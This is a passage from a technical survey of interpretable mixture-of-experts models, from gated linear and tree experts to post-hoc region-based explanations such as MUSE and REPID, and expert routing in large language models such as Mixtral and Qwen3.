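score 1 = −0.05xₜ₋₁ + 0.03xₜ₋₂ + 0.90xₜ₋₃ + 0.38e₁ − 0.06e₂

score 2 = −0.03xₜ₋₁ + 0.11xₜ₋₂ + 0.08xₜ₋₃ + 0.23e₁ + 0.05e₂

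If score 1 is higher, the model uses expert 1, and otherwise it uses expert 2:

expert 1: forecast = −0.049xₜ₋₁ − 0.29xₜ₋₂ + 1.17xₜ₋₃

expert 2: forecast = −0.081xₜ₋₁ − 0.23xₜ₋₂ + 1.13xₜ₋₃

Anyone with a calculator can reproduce every forecast, but it is much harder to say what the two regimes are. Only the difference between the scores affects the choice:

score 1 − score 2 = −0.02xₜ₋₁ − 0.08xₜ₋₂ + 0.82xₜ₋₃ + 0.15e₁ − 0.11e₂

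If the errors are small, the choice depends almost entirely on xₜ₋₃. If the readings were rescaled so that zero is the average, as forecasters often do, expert 1 handles cases where xₜ₋₃ was above average. It is odd for the oldest reading to matter most, so the published labels may be in reverse order. In that case, the closest name for expert 1's regime would be "consumption is currently high".

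Even that name doesn't account for the errors. IME squares them, so they can't be negative. The positive coefficient on e₁ therefore makes the gate more likely to choose expert 1 after expert 1 has made large errors, and the same is true of expert 2. A reader can see this in the equation, but it would be difficult to explain to an electricity company. To sort a new case, the company would also need a record of both experts' past errors.

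The division also makes little difference to the forecast. If all three readings equal 1, expert 1 predicts 0.831 and expert 2 predicts 0.819. People who distinguish between high and low consumption would presumably expect the rules to differ more.

### Recovering known regimes

To check whether IME finds the right regimes, Ismail and colleagues built data with known regimes. In one test, the output equalled one of three features, depending on the part of the data. Both the linear gate and the neural gate sent most cases from each part to a separate expert.

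However, the experts did not always learn the right rule. With the linear gate, each expert gave the most weight to the correct feature, but with the neural gate, the expert for cases where the output was x₁ gave the most weight to x₂. Anyone reading that expert's equation would have learned something false about the data, even though the gate had grouped the cases correctly. Ismail and colleagues suggest using such checks to find faulty experts, but nobody knows the true rule for real data.

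Another test used a series whose behaviour changed over time. The model with a linear gate switched between all three of its experts as the behaviour changed. The model with a neural gate also switched, but used only two experts.

On real data, people also have to choose the number of experts. The error on the Rossmann data kept falling until there were about 40 linear experts or 20 soft trees. A shop manager might have names for "school holiday" and "promotion week", but probably not for 40 kinds of sales day. Ismail and colleagues accept that using fewer experts may make the model easier to interpret.

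### Trees and other kinds of expert

The Mixture of Decision Trees, which Brüggenjürgen and colleagues proposed in 2022, combines a linear gate with trees only two or three tests deep. *A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Chatterjee, Dey and Bose, 2026) extends it to other kinds of expert. The extended model combines trees, straight-line classifiers (linear support vector machines) and quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA), which fits an oval cloud of points to each class and can produce curved boundaries.

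Training alternates between two steps. The program first works out how responsible each expert is for each case:

responsibility of expert j = gⱼ(x) · pⱼ(y) / the sum of this product over all experts

Here gⱼ(x) is the gate's weight for expert j, and pⱼ(y) is the probability that expert j gives to the correct class. If two experts have equal weights and give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 to the correct class, their responsibilities are 0.75 and 0.25. The program then retrains each expert, counting each case in proportion to the expert's responsibility for it, and adjusts the gate's weights towards the responsibilities.

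Chatterjee and colleagues compared their mixture with the trees-only version on eight artificial and eight real datasets. The table shows some of the results. Each accuracy is the higher of those obtained at two tree depths.

| Dataset | Trees only | Mixed experts | Average use of mixed experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four oval clouds (artificial) | 0.64 | 0.69 | QDA 100% |
| Six radial sectors (artificial) | 0.89 | 0.92 | QDA 100% |
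| Kinked boundary (artificial) | 0.94 | 0.94 | Tree 19%, line 40%, QDA 42% |
| Income | 0.849 | 0.850 | Tree 8%, line 90%, QDA 2% |
| Rice varieties | 0.92 | 0.93 | Tree 42%, line 24%, QDA 34% |
| Sonar signals | 0.72 | 0.73 | Tree 33%, line 0.3%, QDA 67% |

The clearest gains come from artificial datasets where one QDA expert handled every case, so they don't show that dividing the data helped. On all eight real datasets, the two methods were within about one percentage point of each other. The comparison also slightly favours the mixed experts, because when one expert handled more than 90% of cases, Chatterjee and colleagues also trained that expert alone and reported the higher of the two accuracies.

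The kinked boundary has two straight segments, so the natural division has two parts. The mixture used three, with a straight-line expert on the left, QDA on the right and a tree in a lower central area. The mixture was no more accurate than using trees alone.

Chatterjee and colleagues hope that the type of expert will help people talk about a model, since a specialist can be told that one prediction came from a tree and another from a straight line. But the type of expert describes the shape of a boundary rather than a kind of patient or customer. They acknowledge that they have not tested whether people find the explanations useful.

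### Several experts for each feature

Xiong, Sinha and Zhang (2026), in *Neural Additive Experts*, apply the idea to single features. They start from the additive model, which predicts by summing a separate contribution from each feature. People can read such a model from one graph per feature, but it can't represent a feature whose effect depends on another feature.

Neural Additive Experts gives each feature several experts instead of one. All of a feature's experts receive only that feature, while the gate uses all the features to decide how to weight them:

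contribution of feature i = rᵢ₁ · oᵢ₁ + … + rᵢₖ · oᵢₖ

The r terms are the gate's weights and the o terms are the experts' outputs. The prediction is still a sum of one contribution per feature, but each contribution can now depend on the context.

In a simulation, the output was x₁ − ½ plus a wave when a second feature was 1, and x₁ − ½ minus the same wave when it was −1. An ordinary additive model learned a nearly straight line, because the two waves cancel on average. The new model recovered both curves. On California house prices, the contribution it learned for longitude varied widely between −120 and −119 degrees. Plotting latitude as well showed that coastal areas in that range raise the predicted price, while other places at the same longitude may lower it. House buyers would recognise "coastal" as a context, so the learned distinction matches one that people use.

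A penalty on disagreement between a feature's experts controls how much the context matters. The additivity score in the table is 1 when each feature's contribution depends only on that feature's own value.

| Penalty strength | Additivity | Error on house prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.522 | 0.451 |
| 0.1 | 0.562 | 0.451 |
| 1 | 0.639 | 0.458 |
| 10 | 0.897 | 0.515 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.582 |

For comparison, the error was 0.572 for the ordinary additive network and 0.443 for XGBoost, a strong black-box method. The model nearly matches XGBoost only when the gate is free to change the contributions, and it loses its advantage over the additive network when the penalty forces it to be additive.

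Xiong and colleagues stress that a reader needs only one graph per feature. For 30 features that is 30 graphs, while a model that also had a graph for every pair of features would need 465. But each of the 30 graphs shows a range of possible contributions, and to find where a particular house falls in that range, the reader has to work through the gate's calculation.

### Different divisions with the same predictions

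A learned regime is worth naming only if it reflects the data rather than an accident of training. Statisticians call a model's parameters identifiable if only one set of values produces a given pattern of predictions. The parameters of mixtures of experts are often not identifiable.

Some failures are harmless. Swapping the numbers that label two experts changes nothing that matters. Adding the same amount to every score in a gate also leaves its choices unchanged, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. In the electricity model, the 0.90 in front of xₜ₋₃ in score 1 can be interpreted only by comparing it with the 0.08 in score 2.

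A more serious problem arises when the experts can change. Suppose location should add $50,000 to a house's price on the coast. Two experts could output +$100,000 and −$100,000 with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, or +$500,000 and −$500,000 with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. Both combinations give $50,000. Xiong and colleagues use pairs like these, which work at any scale above a minimum, to prove that Neural Additive Experts can represent interactions. Their penalty on disagreement between experts favours the smaller numbers. IME avoids this problem in its finished models by using one expert at a time.

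But choosing one expert at a time doesn't make the regimes unique. In the invented hospital, the correct prediction depends on oxygen for surgical patients and on breathing for medical patients. Suppose a mixture has learned an oxygen expert, which predicts yes when oxygen is low, and a breathing expert, which predicts yes when breathing is fast. Gate A sends surgical patients to the oxygen expert. Gate B sends a patient there if at least two of these are true: the patient is surgical, their oxygen is low, and their breathing is fast.

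| Unit | Oxygen | Breathing | Correct prediction | Expert under gate A | Expert under gate B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical | Low | Fast | Yes | Oxygen | Oxygen |
| Surgical | Low | Normal | Yes | Oxygen | Oxygen |
| Surgical | Normal | Fast | No | Oxygen | Oxygen |
| Surgical | Normal | Normal | No | Oxygen | Breathing |
| Medical | Low | Fast | Yes | Breathing | Oxygen |
| Medical | Low | Normal | No | Breathing | Breathing |
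| Medical | Normal | Fast | Yes | Breathing | Breathing |
| Medical | Normal | Normal | No | Breathing | Breathing |

The model predicts correctly for every patient with either gate. Both gates are linear and send half the patients to each expert. A doctor who inspected the groups would probably call them "surgical" and "medical" under gate A, and "sicker" and "less sick" under gate B. More patients of the same kinds would not show which description was right, because the two models always make the same predictions.

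The ambiguity comes from patients for whom both experts give the same answer. The table has four such types of patient, and a gate can send each type to either expert, so 16 divisions give identical predictions. Only one of them matches the hospital's units. The electricity model has a similar weakness. Its two experts give such similar forecasts that moving the boundary would barely change the error, so the data provide little evidence about where the boundary belongs.

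For this reason, theoretical work treats predictions and parameters as separate problems. *On Bayesian Softmax-Gated Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) analyses how well a mixture learns the distribution of outcomes as the data grow, and separately how well it recovers the experts and the gate. Naming a regime depends on the second, which requires specially designed measures of error to deal with what the paper calls the "complex identifiability structure" of these models. Chatterjee and colleagues say it is still unknown which of the existing guarantees hold when the experts are of different kinds.

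### Whether a regime survives retraining

The published experiments provide little evidence of how often regimes change in practice. Ismail and colleagues report the spread of IME's errors, but two runs can have the same error and different regimes, as the two gates do. Chatterjee and colleagues used the same starting procedure throughout to reduce random variation, so most of the variation in their results comes from how they split the data into training and test sets. For one artificial dataset, they list two patterns of use. QDA handles every case in one pattern and shares the cases with a tree in the other. The accuracies for the two tree depths were 0.99 and 0.97.

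Wu and colleagues compared runs on the sepsis data from different starting points. With a strong tree penalty, the runs produced surrogate trees of nearly identical shape and size. This is encouraging, but the comparison covers the trees that describe the network, not the hidden states of the combined model.

A researcher could test a mixture by training it several times, pairing the experts from different runs that share the most cases, and counting how many cases stay with the same expert. In the hospital example, the models with gates A and B make identical predictions but assign only 75% of patients to the same expert. Two unrelated divisions into equal halves would match for about 50% of patients. If a name such as "sicker patients" fits the groups from one run but not the next, it describes only that run's grouping of the hospital's patients.

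Extra constraints can make one division more likely than the others. A penalty on the number of features in the gate would favour gate A, which uses only the unit, over gate B, which uses three features. The penalty works here because the recognisable division is also the simplest. It doesn't guarantee a stable gate on real data, where features overlap. The gate in Pradier and colleagues' HIV model had a similar penalty, but many of its weights were still unstable.

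## Dividing a model that is already trained

A hospital that buys a finished model has no influence over its training, but its doctors may still want to know how the model makes predictions for surgical patients. An engineer can run many patients' data through the model, record the predictions and look for groups of patients whose predictions fit a short description.

Unlike in regional tree regularization, the choice of regions here changes only the description of the model, so it can't build beliefs into the model or make its predictions worse or simpler.

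### Rules on two levels

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019) present Model Understanding through Subspace Explanations (MUSE) in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*. MUSE grew out of the 2017 method that gives separate rules for, say, patients over 50 and patients under 30. It describes a classifier with two levels of if-then rules. The outer condition specifies a region, and the inner rules describe what the model does there. For a model that predicts depression, an outer condition might be "smokes and does not exercise", and an inner rule might be "if the person sleeps badly, predict depression".

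The program first lists every condition, or combination of conditions, that holds for at least 1% of the people in the data. It then searches for the set of rules with the highest score, which is a weighted sum of five terms:

| Term | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Fidelity | Fewer cases where a rule and the model give different predictions |
| Coverage | More cases that meet at least one rule |
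| Rule overlap | Fewer cases that meet several rules |
| Feature overlap | Fewer features that appear in both outer conditions and inner rules |
| Length | Fewer conditions in total |

Explanations also have fixed size limits, which in the experiments were 20 rules, five regions and seven tests in any one condition. If no rule applies to a person, the explanation gives the model's most common prediction for such people. If several apply, it uses the rule that agrees with the model most often.

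Users can choose which features the program uses to build the outer conditions. A doctor who picks smoking and exercise gets regions defined by those two habits. The search still sets the exact conditions, so a doctor who picks age might get a border at 47 when the hospital's guidelines change at 50. Rare contexts are also ruled out, because each outer condition must cover at least 1% of the people in the data, or about 330 of the roughly 33,000 people in the depression data.

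Lakkaraju and colleagues prove that their search reaches at least about a fifth of the best possible score, but this guarantee is weak. The score starts from a large total, which keeps every term positive, and subtracts points for each fault. An explanation with no rules has no faults, so it loses no points. With 100 possible outer conditions, 100 possible inner ones and equal weights, the fidelity term alone gives an empty explanation 10,000 points per patient, and covering a patient adds only one more.

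On a five-layer network trained on the depression data, MUSE reached a fidelity of about 80% with an average of 10 conditions per rule, while the other methods needed at least 20. Lakkaraju and colleagues had reported about 85% at the same length for the earlier version of the method. They also found that five regions were enough for 85%, whereas LIME needed about 20 local models. MUSE's rules covered 95% to 98% of people, and only 1% to 2% of cases fell under more than one rule.

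MUSE's rules were shorter than those of interpretable decision sets, an older method with a single level of rules, but MUSE did no better when the researchers measured length by the number of rules. They also simulated users choosing the features, using 100 random choices, and compared MUSE with a procedure that made a region for every combination of the features' values and then fitted rules inside each. At the same fidelity, MUSE needed 22% fewer rules than decision sets fitted in this way, and 38% fewer than Bayesian decision lists, which are ordered chains of if-else rules. Letting the program merge or ignore some of the combinations therefore made the explanations shorter.

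Lakkaraju and colleagues also tested whether people could use the rules. They showed each of 33 people one explanation and asked five questions, such as whether a 65-year-old woman was certain to be labelled healthy and, if not, what else had to be true. Another 11 people answered the same questions with MUSE explanations built around the features in each question.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Seconds per question |
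|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision list | 83.7% | 368.5 |
| Interpretable decision set | 89.2% | 231.1 |
| MUSE | 94.5% | 160.1 |
| MUSE, customised to the question | 98.3% | 78.3 |

If the 33 people were divided equally, each method received 55 answers, and MUSE produced about three more correct answers than decision sets. The savings in time are more impressive. However, an answer counted as correct if it matched the explanation, even if the network would have done something else, so the study measured how well people read the rules rather than how well they could predict the network. The customised explanations also had an unusual advantage, because the researchers knew the question in advance and chose the features to match.

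### Splitting where a feature's effect changes

Regional effect methods search for places where a feature starts to influence the prediction differently. For each case, the engineer changes one feature step by step while keeping the others fixed, and records the prediction each time. These predictions form an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve for that case. The average of all the ICE curves is the partial dependence curve, a common global explanation.

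The average can hide important differences. In a model of bicycle hire, the hour of the day affects demand differently on working days and days off. A single curve for all days blurs the two patterns, although everyone recognises "working day" as a context.

Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, divide the cases so that the curves within each region have similar shapes. They first centre each curve by subtracting its own average, because two curves that differ only in height show the same effect. They then measure how much the curves in a region vary:

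spread = sum over cases and feature values of (case's centred curve − region's average centred curve)²

The program tries every cut-off on each of the other features and keeps the split with the lowest total spread across the two new regions. It then repeats this inside each region, as CART does when it builds a tree.

An example from Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, shows how an effect can disappear from the average. The true function is

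prediction = 3x₁ + x₃ if x₃ is positive, and −3x₁ + x₃ otherwise

The table follows four invented cases as x₁ changes from −1 to 0 to 1.

| Case | x₃ | Predictions | Centred curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.8 | 2.2, −0.8, −3.8 | 3, 0, −3 |
| B | −0.4 | 2.6, −0.4, −3.4 | 3, 0, −3 |
| C | 0.4 | −2.6, 0.4, 3.4 | −3, 0, 3 |
| D | 0.8 | −2.2, 0.8, 3.8 | −3, 0, 3 |

The average centred curve is 0, 0, 0, so x₁ appears to have no effect, even though it strongly affects all four predictions. Each curve contributes 3² + 0² + 3² = 18 to the spread, for a total of 72. Separating only case D from the others reduces the total to 48. The program chooses to split at x₃ = 0 instead, because the curves within each region are then identical and the spread is zero. Increasing x₁ lowers the prediction in one region and raises it in the other.

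Herbinger and colleagues trained a small neural network on 500 noisy examples of this function. The global curve for x₁ was nearly flat. Their method, GADGET, made one split at about x₃ = 0, which removed almost all of the spread.

A single split is enough here because the effect reverses abruptly. If the model instead contained the product x₁ × x₂, the slope of x₁ would rise steadily with x₂. With x₂ evenly distributed, one split in the middle would leave 25% of the spread, and four equal regions would leave about 6%. Adding regions would keep reducing the spread, but none of the borders would mark a real change of rule.

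Real models fall in between. For a random forest that predicted who survived the sinking of the Titanic, REPID divided the effect of age mainly by sex, passenger class and fare. For men in the middle and lower classes, predicted survival fell steeply between infancy and the age of 20 to 30. For women who had paid a high fare or travelled in the upper or middle classes, predicted survival was high at every age. Passengers would have recognised most of these distinctions. However, the splits removed only 64% of the spread between passengers' curves, so passengers in the same group could still have quite different curves.

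REPID finds regions for one feature at a time. The regions for age may differ from those for fare, and a doctor with 35 measurements could end up with 35 sets of regions. GADGET instead adds up the spread for all the features of interest and chooses one set of regions for them together. It also lets the engineer decide which features may define the regions.

That choice could help test whether human contexts match the model's divisions. An engineer could run GADGET once with only the care unit as a possible border and again with every feature allowed. Suppose the best unrestricted division into five regions removed 70% of the spread. If the five care units removed 65%, the doctors' contexts would match the changes in the model's behaviour well, but if they removed only 5%, the model's behaviour would mostly change along other borders. This test measures the match fairly because, unlike the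 penalty in regional regularization, it can't make the contexts fit better.

Effect curves show how a prediction changes with each feature, but they add up to the model's predictions only if no interactions remain within the region. They can also depend on cases that never occur. For example, changing age to 3 and keeping everything else fixed may produce a married three-year-old with two children. GADGET can instead use accumulated local effects, which compare predictions over small changes among cases that already have similar values.

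### Route, Interpret, Repeat

MUSE and the regional effect methods still use the original model to make predictions. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, gradually replace it with a mixture of experts. They assume that a trained network contains several simple models, each suited to different cases.

Their method, Route, Interpret, Repeat, works on image classifiers. A program first learns to detect named concepts, such as "solid belly pattern", from the network's internal representation of an image. It keeps only the concepts that it can detect reliably. Each round then has three steps:

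1. Route: a selector looks at the concepts in an image and decides whether to send it to a new expert. It must send at least a set share of the images, or it could pick only a few very easy ones.
2. Interpret: the expert learns to copy the network's output for those images, using logical rules over the concepts.
3. Repeat: the program adjusts the last layers of the original network to model what the expert failed to explain. This residual network handles the remaining images and becomes the starting point for the next round.

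The rounds stop when the experts cover at least 90% of images or the residual network's accuracy falls below 70%. In the experiments, this took three to six experts.

Different experts can use different rules to reach the same answer. When the network recognised a bay-breasted warbler, one expert's rules included a solid belly pattern and another's included a multicoloured back. A single set of rules for the whole dataset used the same concepts for every warbler.

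The table gives accuracy for the bird and animal images, and AUC for the medical images. The last column shows an alternative that Ghosh and colleagues tested, in which a single set of logical rules makes predictions for all the images and a residual network corrects those predictions.

| Images | Original network | Experts alone | Share covered | Experts and residual | One rule set and residual |
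|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (ResNet) | 0.88 | 0.86 | 90% | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Birds (transformer) | 0.92 | 0.91 | 95% | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Animals (ResNet) | 0.89 | 0.87 | 91% | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Animals (transformer) | 0.99 | 0.97 | 94% | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 0.96 | 0.95 | 90% | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Skin lesions (ISIC) | 0.85 | 0.84 | 94% | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Fluid on chest X-rays | 0.91 | 0.87 | 98% | 0.86 | 0.87 |

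The new system scores 0.02 to 0.05 below the original network on every dataset. The experts' scores alone nearly match the original's, but they leave out the hardest images, which the experts pass on to a residual network. For the first bird model, the experts pass on 10% of the images, and the scores imply that the residual network classifies roughly 66% of those correctly. If the original network did equally well on them, it must have classified about 90% of the other images correctly, compared with 86% for the experts.

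The undivided rules with a residual network score at least as well as the divided ones on all seven rows, so dividing the images doesn't make the complete system more accurate. It does make more of the predictions readable. The residual network contributes to every prediction in the undivided system, but in the mixture it contributes to only 2% to 10% of them, and those images are left unexplained.

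The experts' regions are also hard to name. The selectors take named concepts as input, but they are neural networks, so their selections are as opaque as those of IME's neural gate.

One experiment shows how a description can lead people to change a model. Ghosh and colleagues trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using photographs in which most waterbirds appeared over water and most landbirds in forests. It recognised 96% of waterbirds on water but only 67% of those on land. For one waterbird that the network had mistaken for a landbird, the experts' rules included the concept "forest". The researchers then retrained the network with extra layers that removed information about the background, and the experts they built from the new network recognised about 90% of waterbirds in both settings. The rules helped to reveal the problem, but the researchers had to retrain the network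 to apply their belief that backgrounds shouldn't matter.

### An explanation that hides race

*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) raises a more serious objection to describing finished models by region. It showed that an explanation can agree with a model almost everywhere and still persuade people to trust the model when they would reject it if they saw how it worked.

Lakkaraju and Bastani began by asking 47 law students which features a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit a crime while on bail. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use past jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two features the students wanted.

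Next, they adapted MUSE to leave out chosen features and include others, and used it to produce three explanations of this model. They showed each of 41 students either the model's own rules or one of the explanations and asked whether the student would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
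| Explanation with race, gender, jail terms and court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these four features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with jail terms and court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

The groups were small: the percentages suggest that one of the 11 students who saw the model's own rules trusted it, compared with eight of the nine who saw the last explanation. If the two displays had made no difference, random assignment would produce a gap this large in the same direction only about once in 1,700 times. But the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be due to chance. All the students had been warned that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, and their written reasons mostly concerned whether race and gender appeared.

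The choice of regions was part of the deception. The model's outer conditions separated African American defendants from everyone else. The most trusted explanation instead separated felonies from misdemeanours and divided the misdemeanours by number of previous arrests. Lawyers have names for felonies and misdemeanours, can sort cases into them and expect different rules for each. The explanation used contexts that its readers recognised, and it agreed with the model on 98.2% of cases, but it concealed the model's most important division, which was by race.

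High fidelity couldn't prevent this because it measures only how often the explanation's predictions match the model's, regardless of the reasons behind them. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even perfect fidelity is not enough. Suppose two features always have the same value in the data. A model that uses one and an explanation that uses the other will agree on every case, so no test on those data can tell them apart. Real features are rarely identical, but several together can often reveal a person's race.

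An overall average can also hide errors in one group. The test set contained about 8,000 defendants, so a fidelity of 98.2% means the explanation and the model disagreed on about 144 of them. The fidelity would be the same whether these disagreements were spread evenly across groups or all concerned African American defendants.

### What defenders can answer

Lakkaraju and Bastani set out to write misleading explanations, and their model was easier to imitate than most because it was itself a short list of two-level rules. On a deep network, MUSE reached a fidelity of only about 80% to 85%. This difference doesn't help defenders much, because an explanation with lower fidelity has more room to leave things out. A program that isn't designed to deceive could also omit race by accident. The explanations with and without race differed in fidelity by less than one percentage point, so a small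 preference for shorter rules could decide which one a user sees.

Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest letting people question the model. With MUSE, a user who asks how a model treats different races gets rules with race in the outer conditions. In a further test, six law students used MUSE to explore the same model with regions of their choice, and only one trusted the model. This is a good argument for letting users choose the contexts, although six people is a very small sample. Letting them choose also works only if they know what to ask and the seller lets them ask it.

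Engineers can also change a defendant's race in the data, leave everything else the same and see whether the prediction changes. This works even when two features always occur together, because the engineers create cases where they don't. Engineers build effect curves from these tests. But if the model uses a defendant's postcode as a substitute for race, changing the recorded race has no effect, so engineers have to test the postcode too.

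Measuring fidelity separately for each race would catch errors concentrated in one group, but would miss an explanation that copies the model's behaviour using substitute features. Regional tree regularization has the same weakness because its trees only describe the network. Reading the rules that make the predictions avoids this problem. In the bail experiment, all but one of the students who saw those rules refused to trust the model.

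## Experts inside large language models

Designers build many large language models as mixtures of experts to save computing power, since such a model uses only some of its parameters for each word. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) presents an early open example, Mixtral, which has 47 billion parameters and uses 13 billion at a time. If the experts in a model like this matched contexts such as biology or computer code, people could learn how it was handling a text by checking which experts were active.

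### One choice per token and layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, a list of numbers called the hidden state represents the token together with information from the text before it. Every mixture layer has its own experts and its own gate, which engineers call a router. The router multiplies the hidden state x by a grid of learned numbers W to get one score per expert, and keeps only the k highest scores:

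weights = softmax(the k highest scores in x · W)

As in any mixture, the output is the weighted sum of the experts' outputs. Mixtral has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. If the two highest scores are 2 and 1, those experts get weights of about 0.73 and 0.27, and the other six are not used. The router chooses again for the next token, unlike InterpretCC's gate, which chooses once for a whole input.

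Mixtral uses two of eight experts in each of its 32 layers. There are 28 possible pairs per layer, so a token could take 28³² different paths, or about 2 × 10⁴⁶. Newer models allow far more combinations. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model that several of the studies below examine, has 48 layers and uses eight of 128 experts in each, which gives about 1.4 trillion combinations per layer. Experts are numbered separately in each layer, so expert 3 in one layer has no special link to expert 3 in the next.

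A model could therefore spread what it has learned about biology over many combinations of experts, so it may not have an expert for biology. It could still have one despite the number of possible paths, because it may use only a small fraction of them.

### Why load balancing matters

Like the utilisation term in IME, a load-balancing penalty stops a few experts from taking over:

penalty = n × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + fₙPₙ)

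Here n is the number of experts, f is the share of tokens that an expert receives, and P is the average probability that the router gives it. With four experts and one expert per token, perfectly even use gives a penalty of 4 × (4 × 0.25 × 0.25) = 1. Sending every token to one expert with certainty raises the penalty to 4.

The penalty formula has no term for topic, so its effect on how the router divides topics among experts depends on which texts go into the averages. Suppose the program computes the penalty on a batch containing only biology papers. A router that sends all biology to one expert gets the highest possible penalty, and can lower it only by spreading the papers over several experts. If the batch contains equal amounts of biology, law, code and poetry, the router can give each subject its own expert and still get the minimum penalty of 1.

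In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue that small batches push routers away from dividing text by subject. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) reach a similar conclusion by proving, in a simplified model, that the load-balancing penalty trains the router to ignore whatever all the hidden states have in common. In a batch of biology papers, that would include the subject. They suggest this could explain why, in an earlier experiment by Qiu and colleagues, a model balanced over small batches used the same experts for every topic.

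### The first analyses

Jiang and colleagues looked for topic experts in Mixtral by counting how many tokens from different sources of text went to each expert in the first, middle and last layers. The counts were very similar for scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. They differed slightly only for a collection of artificially generated maths problems.

The choice of expert did follow patterns in the form of the text. The word "self" in Python code often went to the same expert, and so did the spaces that indent code. In the middle layer, two consecutive tokens also had the same first-choice expert 24% to 28% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance.

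*OpenMoE* (2024) reports a similar lack of specialisation by domain in another model, and no notable specialisation by programming language. Experts specialised more clearly by natural language, such as English or French. They specialised most strongly by individual token, with many tokens going to the same few experts whatever the surrounding text.

*OLMoE* (2024) introduced separate measures of specialisation by domain and by vocabulary for a model with 64 experts per layer, eight of them active. It also found that the division forms early. After 40% of training, up to about 80% of the router's choices already matched those of the finished model, compared with 12.5% by chance.

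The results from Mixtral and OpenMoE may not hold for later models. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick attribute Mixtral's lack of specialisation to the way its experts probably started, as copies of the same part of an older model. They think OpenMoE had too little training for its routing to become sensitive to context.

### The same word in different contexts

A router could respond to a text's topic, to the individual word or to the word's position. Counting tokens by source can't separate these influences, because a biology paper differs from other texts in both vocabulary and topic. Researchers can instead keep the word fixed and change its context.

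*Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) compared pairs of sentences that shared a word, which had the same meaning in some pairs and different meanings in others. Every model used fewer of the same experts for the shared word when its meaning differed, and the gap between the two kinds of pairs widened in the middle layers. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick ran an everyday text and a programming text, both containing the word "apple", through gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The first layer used mostly the same experts for the word in both texts, but later layers used fewer of the same ones.

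*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) gives another example, from a model with an unusual router. For the word "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "the central bank", the overlap (the number of experts used in both cases divided by the number used in either) was 14% at the first two routing steps and 33% at the third. One word in two phrases is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the larger test.

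These experiments show that routing depends on meaning as well as spelling, but not that it follows topics, because a router could separate two senses of "bank" by grammar or by the neighbouring words.

Researchers have given less attention to a token's position in the text, but *On the Spatial Structure of Mixture-of-Experts in Transformers* (2025) reports preliminary evidence that it also affects routing. Mixtral often sends consecutive tokens to the same experts, but this doesn't establish an effect of position, because neighbouring tokens usually belong to the same sentence and concern the same subject. If position does matter, readers will have no familiar name for part of what an expert handles, unless that part corresponds to something like the opening of a document.

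### Nine subjects and one committee

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether different topics use different experts. They grouped the 57 school and professional subjects in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, into nine domains such as physics, humanities, and business and law. For each domain and layer, they listed the experts to which the router gave the most weight, then compared the lists.

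Wang, Xu and colleagues found an average overlap of about 0.87 in all three models they examined, including Qwen3-30B-A3B. Two lists of eight experts that share seven have an overlap of 7/9, or 0.78, so most of the lists were nearly identical. They call the shared experts a "standing committee". From examples, they conclude that the committee handles syntax and the structure of reasoning, while less frequently used experts handle knowledge of particular subjects.

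The overlap may partly reflect how they measured it. By default, they recorded the routing at the last token of each question. MMLU questions share a format, so a biology question and a law question could end in the same token, and the router might respond to the format instead of the subject.

A finding by Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick adds to this concern. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, an exam question and an article about the history of Wimbledon activated almost the same experts while the model read them. Once the model began to answer the question, its choice of experts diverged from the pattern for the article. An analysis of the prompt alone would miss this difference.

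The same researchers found that even a single maths problem doesn't have a characteristic set of experts. They compared the experts activated by different models' written solutions to 30 competition questions. Two models' solutions to the same question shared about 60% of their most-used experts. One model's solutions to different questions shared about as many, so a model's way of writing seems to affect routing as much as the problem does.

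They trace this to how routers calculate their scores. Each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, so tokens with similar hidden states must get similar scores, but tokens with very different hidden states can too. Knowing which expert is active therefore isn't enough to identify the kind of text that activated it.

### Experts for Java and punctuation

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, also examined Qwen3-30B-A3B and reached a more favourable conclusion. They object that earlier studies counted which experts the router selected, even though a selected expert may contribute little. They also object that researchers choose categories such as "code" and "maths" in advance, and that these are too broad for a layer with 128 experts.

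Researchers have used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's output as a combination of a few active features from a very large set. People or language models can name a feature from the texts that activate it. One feature, for example, is active only at the "<=" sign in a binary search, a standard way to find an item in a sorted list.

Because the layer's output is a sum over experts, the strength of each feature splits exactly into a contribution from each active expert, plus a constant:

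contribution of an expert = its router weight × (its output · the feature's encoder weights)

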